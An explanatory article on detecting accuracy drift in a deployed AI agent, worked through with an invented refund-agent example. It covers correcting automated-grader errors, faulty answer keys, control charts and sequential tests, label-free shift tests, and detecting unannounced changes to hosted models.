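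The correction formula is more accurate when the labels are old. Suppose the shop reuses May's labels in June, after the true failure rate has risen from 1.3% to 3%. If the grader still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate, it flags 3.37% of June's sessions, which the correction formula converts to the true 3%. The original prediction-powered method gives 2.6% and the weighted version only about 2%, because both assume that the labelled sessions represent the current ones. Lee and colleagues chose the correction formula for this reason. A shop that labels a fresh random sample each month can use the weighted version.

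### When the grader changes

Replacing the grader can look like a change in the agent. If the shop switches to a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the flagged rate rises from 2% to 3.1%, even though the agent fails as often as before.

A grading model's verdicts can change a lot between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

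Newer graders can also be more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models on a fixed set of research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, while it was unclear whether the newer Gemma was stricter or more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed.

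Running the old and new graders on the same old sessions shows how much the change of grader shifts the flag rate. If the old grader flags 1,000 of 50,000 sessions and the new one flags 1,557, the 1.1-point increase comes from the change of grader. This comparison needs no human labels. To find out which grader is more accurate, staff need to check only the sessions where the two disagree.

Two graders could each flag 1,000 sessions and agree on only half of them, so matching totals don't show that they are interchangeable. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating when only the overall level of the scores has shifted, rescoring old cases when their ranking has changed, and not using a grader whose scores no longer separate good work from bad. Their proposed check takes about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of cases. They set its thresholds after seeing some of the data, so it needs more testing.

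An outside supplier may also change a grader without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, checks for this with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled cases that the current grader rescores repeatedly. Changes in the agent cannot affect these cases, so a shift in their scores points to the grader. If both the anchors and the live sessions trigger alarms, the method attributes the drift to the grader unless the anchors' alarm comes much later.

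Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 rated answers. With 200 anchors and one rescored at every fifth position, the monitor detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored at every twentieth position, it detected the switch in 7% of runs. Having too few anchors can also cause the monitor to attribute a shift in the grader's scores to the system. This happened with the smaller set in 48 of 60 runs of a test that used a larger, artificial shift.

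### Faulty answer keys

Grading against an answer key avoids the errors of a language model grader, but the key can be wrong. Suppose the shop extends its returns period and forgets to update the answers to 20 of its 1,000 stress tests. An agent that handles those 20 correctly and fails 10 others would get a failure rate of 3% instead of 1%. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the same 20 are graded wrongly every time.

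Some of the 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench had wrong answers, and others had ambiguous instructions. If the grader rejected the right action on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52% on the original 50 tasks.

Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it also improved the safety and predictability scores of almost every agent. Predictability, which measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved most. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when an error in the answer key causes its answer to be marked wrong.

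Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent graded against a faulty key can fail every run, which counts as consistent. It can also fail both with and without stress, which leaves the ratio between the two accuracies much the same. The 26 remaining tasks may also be easier than the other 24, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

Faulty answer keys can remain in a benchmark even after a review. *SALUS* (2026) checked 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. In a later update, BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of these tasks but not the other 47.

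Language models can help find faulty answer keys. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two models the full record of each failed τ-bench run, the written policy and the answer key, and asked them whether the agent had broken an explicit rule or the task was at fault. Because the models reviewed only failed runs, they could not find a key that accepts a wrong refund. The shop should also have someone read a sample of the runs marked as successes.

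### Errors that correction cannot repair

Each of these corrections depends on human-checked cases that resemble the ones the grader now grades. A new version of the agent can make the checked cases unrepresentative even if customers ask the same questions. Suppose the new version writes more persuasive explanations and the grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. If the true failure rate stays at 1.3%, the old correction gives 0.8%, and failures appear to have fallen by more than a third.

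Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case, using biology questions, in which correction made a comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The correction formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers: sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The weighted prediction-powered method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

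*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends checking a sample of the new version's responses to see whether the old correction still gives the right average. If it doesn't, the operator should recalibrate or stop reporting an absolute level. Passing the check gives only limited reassurance, because a small sample can miss a substantial error.

Using separate error rates for different kinds of cases can help when a grader's accuracy is uneven. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method for such graders. Accuracy can vary widely in hostile tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy changed with the type of attack and the subject. On one measure, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the grader JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack.

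The shop has no grader error rate for a new kind of failure. Suppose 1% of sessions contain known kinds of failure and another 0.5% contain split refunds, which the grader treats as acceptable. The grader flags 1.79% of sessions, and the correction formula with the old error rates gives exactly 1%, which leaves out the split refunds. Staff checking a fresh random sample would find them if they recognised the splitting as a failure. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth, so if the staff also approve split refunds, the corrected rate will still omit them.

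## Tracking accuracy with labelled samples

The direct way to measure accuracy drift is to have people label a random sample of recent cases, then compare the share the system got right with the baseline. The shop that runs the refund agent could label 200 sessions a week and compare the agent's accuracy with its 92% baseline. Staff should mark sessions with no clear right answer as unresolved rather than drop them from the sample.

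### Three causes of drift

Accuracy can change because the cases change, because the correct answers change, or because the system changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms covariate shift and label shift for changes in the cases, and concept drift for changes in the correct answers themselves. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the link between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when flu cases rise in winter. Concept drift occurs, for example, when a new medical guideline redefines who needs treatment.

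Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of ordinary sessions correctly but only 80% of gift returns. If gift returns rise from 20% of sessions to 50% in January, the agent's overall accuracy drops from 92% to 87.5%, although it handles each kind of session as well as before.

Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 without updating the agent. If 3% of sessions concern items returned after 31 to 60 days, and the agent used to refuse all of them correctly, its accuracy falls to 89% solely because the right answer in those sessions has changed.

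A fixed reference set, old cases with known answers that the shop reruns regularly, would not reveal either problem. This table adds a third invented event, an update to the underlying model that makes the agent worse at everything.

| Event | Accuracy on the reference set | Accuracy on a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| More gift returns arrive | 92% | 87.5% |
| The returns period changes but the agent doesn't | 92% | 89% |
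| A model update makes the agent worse | 88% | 88% |

The reference set is still worth keeping. It needs no new labels, so the shop can run it on the day of an update and compare the old and new versions case by case. If accuracy falls on fresh cases but holds on the reference set, the cause is probably a change in the cases or in the correct answers. Staff can tell which by relabelling some old cases under today's rules.

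### Changes the operator cannot see

A business that rents a model may not know when the model changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation.

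Outsiders can still detect many changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words or word fragments, and checked for shifts larger than the usual fluctuation. They found 37 likely changes in 29 of the models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which one detected change matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

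Stability can also depend on who hosts the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial differences between providers running the same model. None of these checks measures accuracy, so anyone who detects a change should rerun their reference set to find out whether the change affects it.

### A control chart for the refund agent

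With 200 labelled sessions a week and a baseline of 92%, the standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or 1.9 percentage points. The lower limit of a control chart, three standard errors below the baseline, is therefore about 86.2%. The shop expects 16 failed sessions a week and raises an alarm at 28 or more. If the agent's accuracy stays at 92%, a false alarm occurs about once in seven years.

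A threshold that gives so few false alarms is slow to detect a real drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls to 89%, the shop expects 22 failures in each weekly sample, and the chance of reaching the 28 needed for an alarm is 11%. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1 / 0.11, or about nine weeks. At 500,000 sessions a month, the agent would fail about 31,000 extra sessions in that time. Labelling 500 sessions a week would cut the wait to about three weeks.

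The chart also treats the baseline as exact. If the shop estimated its 92% baseline from 1,000 sessions, the true figure could easily be 91.1%, and false alarms would occur roughly every 21 months instead of every seven years.

### Adding up small falls

A control chart of this kind ignores last week's result when it judges this week's, so a run of slightly bad weeks never counts as evidence. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

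Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

Here xₜ is the number of failures in week t, and S starts at zero. The shop can set k to 19, halfway between the 16 failures it expects at 92% and the 22 it would expect at 89%. While the agent stays at 92%, S tends to fall by three a week and keeps returning to zero. At 89%, S tends to rise by three a week. With h set to 12, false alarms are about as rare as on the weekly chart.

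| Week | Failures in 200 | Accuracy | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 89% | 0 + 22 − 19 = 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 90% | 3 + 20 − 19 = 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 87.5% | 4 + 25 − 19 = 10 |
| 4 | 21 | 89.5% | 10 + 21 − 19 = 12, alarm |

Each of these invented weeks has well under the weekly limit of 28 failures, but together they trigger the CUSUM. On average, the CUSUM detects a fall in accuracy to 89% in about five weeks, compared with nine for the weekly limit.

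The weekly chart is better at catching a sudden bad week. A week with 29 failures triggers it immediately but raises a CUSUM starting from zero only to 10. The shop can run both if it accepts more false alarms. A CUSUM designed for a three-point fall in accuracy is also slow to detect smaller falls. At 90.5% accuracy, the expected number of failures equals the 19 subtracted each week, so the total doesn't tend to climb.

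### Looking more than once

Each use of an ordinary significance test has a fixed chance of a false alarm, often 5%. If the shop tests every week's sample separately at that rate and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far can push the false alarm rate above its intended level. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of results with an unchanging average and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate held when they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they checked it as data came in, the share of streams with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%. Splitting the 10% across all the planned checks keeps the overall rate within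 that limit but makes real changes harder to detect.

Sequential tests avoid the problem by being valid at every look. One way to see how is to imagine a bet against the agent. The shop starts with an imaginary $1. After each failed session it multiplies its money by 0.11 / 0.08, or 1.375, and after each correct one by 0.89 / 0.92, or 0.967. If the failure rate is still 8%, the bet is fair:

0.08 × 1.375 + 0.92 × 0.967 = 1

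In a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the shop sets an alarm at $20, it can check its balance after every session for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. If the failure rate is 11% from the start, the balance reaches $20 after about three weeks on average.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a more general method that doesn't require guessing the new failure rate and allows for uncertainty in the baseline. It warns when:

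Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the baseline failure rate, and ε is the increase the operator chooses to tolerate. Lₜ is a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began, calculated to hold at all times simultaneously. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most 5%.

The tolerance keeps the test from flagging harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a model trained on clean ones. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digit's position consistently pushed the error rate past the limit, although it looks like the mildest to a person.

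An average taken over the whole monitoring period reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the refund agent is 92% accurate for 40 weeks and then drops to 86%. Even with every session labelled perfectly, the overall average would take another 20 weeks to fall to 90%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every time point and warn when any of the tests does. However, this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a 5% error rate per test and one new test a week, false alarms come at least 20 weeks apart on average. To average seven years between false alarms, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.3% per test. A CUSUM works in much the same way, since it starts accumulating evidence again each time it returns to zero.

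Tracking accuracy this way requires a steady supply of labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using prediction-powered inference to combine true labels with an automated grader's verdicts. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the grader is, because every round includes some true labels. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumptions behind label-free methods difficult to validate.

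### How much accuracy drifts in practice

In an early broad study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments in which a model learned from one year of data and then made predictions at a later date. Quality declined over time in 91% of combinations, although they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for a year and then failed suddenly, while another kind of model remained accurate on the same data.

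The 91% figure is less general than it sounds. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered US airports and 11 covered large company shares, so many of the results are related, like variants of one test template. The models were also small and numerical, and may age differently from a language model.

The best-known early evidence of accuracy drift in language models comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped working through the problem before answering, even when told to think step by step.

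A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this was a change in behaviour and no evidence of lost capability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. The reply tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so testing only primes made a change in guessing look like a collapse in accuracy.

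The revised study, which has equal numbers of primes and composites, supports part of this. Its figures imply that GPT-4 in June was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. But GPT-4 in March scored 84% overall, while always guessing "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The reply left out composites with a prime factor below 30, which are easier and make up about 95% of the composites in the range.

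A change in a model's behaviour can harm an operator as much as a loss of capability. The refund agent's instructions may depend on the model working through the returns policy step by step. If an update stops it doing so, customers get wrong refunds even if the model can still apply the policy correctly. In that case, new instructions might restore the old accuracy.

Recent clinical studies report declines in accuracy that range from slight to severe. Most use the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on patients from 2008 still scored 0.85 on patients from 2018, against 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated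 Infections (2020–2024)*, a model scored 0.92 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data but 0.59 on 2024 cases. There were only 60 cases from 2024, and the 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.70 includes 0.5.

Whether drift is visible can depend on what a model's accuracy is compared with. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data on data from the following six years. Its accuracy averaged 83.0%, slightly above its initial 81.4%, so a comparison with the original figure might have shown no problem. But retraining the model every six months gave 85.9%. Without retraining, the average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed also rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

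The choice of accuracy measure can also mislead. The model in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* had a precision–recall score of 0.881 in its first month and 0.777 over the full year. That score tends to fall when the predicted event becomes rarer, and refusals had dropped from 45% of claims to 33%. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common refusals are, fell by only 0.035. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes the opposite problem. Its model ranked later patients about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.88, but overestimated their risk on average, so a nurse who acted whenever the predicted risk passed 50% would have treated too many patients.

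There is much less evidence on how well monitoring works in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

### Falls that an average hides

A steady average can hide a large fall in accuracy for a small group. If 5% of the shop's customers write in Spanish and the agent's accuracy for them drops from 92% to 72%, overall accuracy falls by one point, to 91%. The weekly chart would take about a year and a half on average to detect that. A random sample of 200 contains about ten Spanish sessions, too few to judge accuracy for that group separately.

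The shop can instead label an extra 100 Spanish sessions each week, which would almost certainly reveal the problem in the first week. It then has to weight each group by its share of traffic to keep the overall figure correct. Separate charts also produce more false alarms. Ten charts that each produce a false alarm every seven years would together produce one about every eight months.

Results can be grouped by kind of behaviour as well as by kind of customer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured how further training altered models' tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting oversight. The change was concentrated in some of these tendencies, and a single overall score would have missed it. Where it finds no drift, the study also reports how large a drift could have gone undetected, and the shop should do the same. If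 two samples of 1,000 sessions both come out at 92%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 2.4 points, so accuracy could still have fallen by two points.

### When the system alters its own labels

A system's actions can change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 80 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 60 of the 80 cases. In the records, only 20 flagged patients deteriorated, so 20% of the warnings seem correct instead of 80%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version may classify similar patients as safe and stop flagging them.

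The refund agent can also prevent the shop from learning the right answer. Say it refuses 2,000 requests a month as suspected fraud. If an honest customer gives up instead of complaining, the shop may count the refusal as correct. Staff can check for these errors by investigating a random 200 of the refused requests, using delivery records and identity documents, which don't depend on the agent's decision. If 60 turn out to be honest, the agent is turning away about 600 honest customers a month, give or take 130.

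Even fresh random samples can't fully correct for this, because customers react to how the agent treats them. If people with complicated claims learn that the agent refuses them and start phoning instead, the remaining sessions are easier, so measured accuracy rises while the service gets worse.

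## Detecting drift when labels are late or missing

Some labels arrive weeks after the sessions they describe. Suppose the shop learns of payments to strangers when the real customers complain, with half of each month's cases reported by the end of that month and the rest over the next two months. If the shop knows of nine such payments on 30 June, the final count for June will probably be about 18. If every earlier month ended up with 12, June looks like an improvement only because half its cases are probably still unreported. The fair comparison is between June's count on 30 June and May's count on 31 May.

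An early outcome can also stand in for a late one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. The shop could count customers who get in touch again about the same order within three days. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. If the shop adds a page for tracking refunds, fewer customers will get in touch again even if the agent is no better.

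Before any outcome arrives, the shop still has the customers' messages, the agent's replies and actions, and sometimes a measure of the agent's confidence. Dolin and colleagues propose testing two separate hypotheses with such data:

no data shift: the old and new cases have the same distribution

no unacceptable decline: M(old) − M(new) ≤ τ

M is a performance measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest fall the operator will tolerate. The operator can compare inputs without labels but needs labels to measure M. In their scheme, an operator who finds evidence of a data shift tests performance, then looks for the groups of patients affected. The scheme covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk. It excludes language models, whose varying replies and invented facts add further problems.

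### Comparing old and new cases

Lenders use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether new loan applicants resemble the ones for whom they built a scoring model. The operator sorts old and new cases into the same groups and calculates:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

This invented table applies the formula to January's rise in gift returns.

| Kind of session | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
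|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.60) = 0.102 |
| Ordinary returns | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.041 |
| Gift returns | 20% | 50% | 0.30 × ln(2.50) = 0.275 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.418 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.418 is large. PSI does not measure whether the change is good or bad. If the shop used January as its new baseline, a return to the usual mix in February would also give a PSI of 0.418, even though the agent's accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 92%.

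The rule of thumb also does not account for sample size. With ten groups and 200 sessions in each sample, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.09 on average, and one above 0.1 about a third of the time. The PSI also depends on how the groups are chosen. It cannot detect a change within a group, such as gift returns that now mostly involve damaged goods, and it has no finite value if a group was empty in the baseline.

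A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large, given the sample sizes. For a single number, such as message length, Dolin and colleagues list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 60% of customers' messages used to be shorter than 30 words and only 45% are now. If the gap is no larger at any other length, the test statistic is 0.15. With 200 messages in each sample, chance would produce a gap of 0.136 or more about 5% of the time, so the shop can conclude that message length has probably changed. With 500,000 in each sample, that threshold falls to 0.0027, and the test will flag differences too small to matter.

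Message length is a crude summary of what a customer wants. To compare meanings, the shop can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then compare the two sets of embeddings with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

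If messages have an average similarity of 0.60 within the old sample, 0.62 within the new one and 0.58 between the two, the MMD is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this, the shop shuffles the messages between the samples 1,000 times and recalculates the MMD each time. If only four shuffles give 0.06 or more, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

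Dolin and colleagues warn that embeddings with many dimensions require larger samples, and that the result depends on how the operator measures similarity. The test also assumes that cases within each period are independent. Fifty nearly identical messages from one fraudster could trigger it, as could comparing a Monday with a Saturday.

The same tests work on the agent's actions. If the agent used to refuse 10% of refund requests and now refuses 14%, it may have become too strict, or it may be responding correctly to a rise in fraud. When only the mix of correct answers changes, the shop can estimate the new mix without labels. Dolin and colleagues point to black box shift estimation, which calculates the mix from a model's outputs and its known error rates, much like the correction formula for automated graders. This method could estimate the amount of fraud only if fraudulent and honest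 requests each look the way they did before.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some models attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. Confidence-based performance estimation averages these numbers to estimate accuracy. Suppose the refund agent's confidence is 95% in ordinary sessions and 80% in gift returns, and these figures match how often it is right. Its average confidence is 92% in a normal month and 87.5% in January, equal to its true accuracy in both months.

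The method requires the agent's confidence to be calibrated on the new cases, meaning that the agent is right in 80% of the sessions where its confidence is 80%. Its confidence also has to be lower in hard cases than in easy ones. If the agent is 95% confident in every session, the shop can use labelled baseline sessions to correct that figure to 92%, but the corrected estimate will still be 92% in January, when the true accuracy is 87.5%.

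Average thresholded confidence is a related method that works even when the scores aren't probabilities. The operator sets a threshold so that the share of labelled baseline cases scoring above it equals the accuracy on that baseline. If the agent got 920 of 1,000 baseline sessions right, the shop sets the threshold so that 920 sessions score above it, say 0.70. If 885 of 1,000 new, unlabelled sessions score above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 88.5%.

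The estimate is correct as long as the number of sessions above the threshold matches the number the agent got right, even if they aren't the same sessions. A model update can end this match. If the new model is more confident but no more accurate, and 950 of 1,000 sessions now score above 0.70, the estimated accuracy rises to 95% while the true accuracy stays at 92%.

### Where label-free methods fail

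The most serious failure occurs when only the correct answers change. When the shop extends its returns period without updating the agent, the agent may keep refusing returns that are now allowed. Its accuracy falls to 89%, but the customers' messages, the agent's replies and its confidence scores may all look the same as before.

Every label-free estimate of accuracy, however sophisticated the method, depends on an assumption about how correct answers relate to what the operator can observe, and the unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose two versions of the same week have identical messages, replies and confidence scores, but the returns period is 30 days in one and 60 in the other. A method that uses only those data must give the same accuracy estimate for both weeks, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

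Inputs can also shift without affecting accuracy. Suppose the shop's website starts adding the order number and a standard greeting to every message. All the embeddings change, and a two-sample test detects the shift within a day, but the agent handles the messages as well as before. This table compares the three cases using invented data.

| Event | PSI for kind of session | Test on embeddings | Average confidence | True accuracy |
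|---|---|---|---|---|
| More gift returns arrive | 0.418 | Alarm | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| The returns period changes but the agent doesn't | 0 | No alarm | 92% | 89% |
| The website adds text to every message | 0 | Alarm | 92% | 92% |

An operator who labels cases only after an input test raises an alarm would miss the middle event and spend staff time on the last one. The test for changed answers in Dolin and colleagues' scheme compares inputs and labels together, so it too needs labels from after release.

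### When the provider changes the model

Unannounced changes to a rented model are easier to detect because the shop can send it the same prompts every time. Any lasting change in the answers must then come from the provider.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting changes in a hosted model as a two-sample problem. They send the model a fixed set of prompts, collect several answers to each, and compare these with answers from a reference copy. They measure the difference using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), counting two answers as similar if they have the same characters or word fragments in the same positions. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model or added a hidden statistical watermark to its text.

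In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven versions differed from the original. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's services passed every test. The paper discloses that Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, and states that none of the companies received the results before publication.

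Differences in output only moderately predict differences in quality. On a programming task, the distance between two hosted versions' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs produced very different text but had almost equally low accuracy, because a program can be wrong in many ways.

The shop can use answers it collected earlier from the same service in place of a reference copy, which it can't obtain for a closed model. It also needs to check often, and later methods have made that much cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses "border inputs", prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to make it give the same word every time.

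Suppose five such prompts each produce either word half the time, and the shop asks each one three times. If the model hasn't changed, each prompt has a 25% chance of producing the same word all three times. The chance that all five do so is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so seeing this would be strong evidence that the model has changed.

In tests on deliberately altered small models, the border-input method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.9. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 a year for Gao and colleagues' test to reach an AUROC of 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 hosted models, the border-input method found eight lasting changes. It did not work on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first word of output was not visible.

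Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of further training by tracking the probabilities of possible next words. However, only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, return those probabilities. Their method also doesn't show what changed. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 likely changes was probably superficial, because the words differed but their probabilities did not.

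*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs a trusted local copy of the model, which limits it to open models. Leshin and colleagues use ordinary prompts and a sequential test whose result the operator can check at any time, as with the imaginary bet against the refund agent.

Passing any of these tests gives only limited reassurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's own on both mathematics and science questions. But according to the study, a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify that the reseller supplies the real model.

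The low price of these checks matters most to researchers who monitor hundreds of services. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models on a set of benchmarks four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A shop with 500,000 sessions a month can afford that, so it could rerun its own reference set every day. This would detect changes and also measure accuracy on refund requests.

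### Faults that the provider missed

Providers can also overlook changes in their own services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
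| Replies contained stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

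Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. On 12 September, 38 days after the fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, that it had identified the root causes.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company relied too heavily on noisy tests. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

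A fault that affects few sessions barely changes the average. If the refund agent's accuracy dropped from 92% to 50% in 0.8% of sessions, its overall accuracy would fall by only a third of a percentage point. If the fault affected 16% of sessions, overall accuracy would fall to 85.3%. Tests for a changed model can also miss a rare fault. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests, fifteen test requests would have only an 11% chance of including an affected one, and one odd answer would not normally trigger an alarm.

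A later case involved the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to a setting that had produced slightly worse results in its own tests. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

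The model's API was unaffected, so test requests sent to it would have shown nothing unusual. The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) reports that many staff had also been using builds that differed from the public one.

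One user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline without any labels. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms match closely. The shop could track a similar measure, the share of refunds where the agent looked up the order first.

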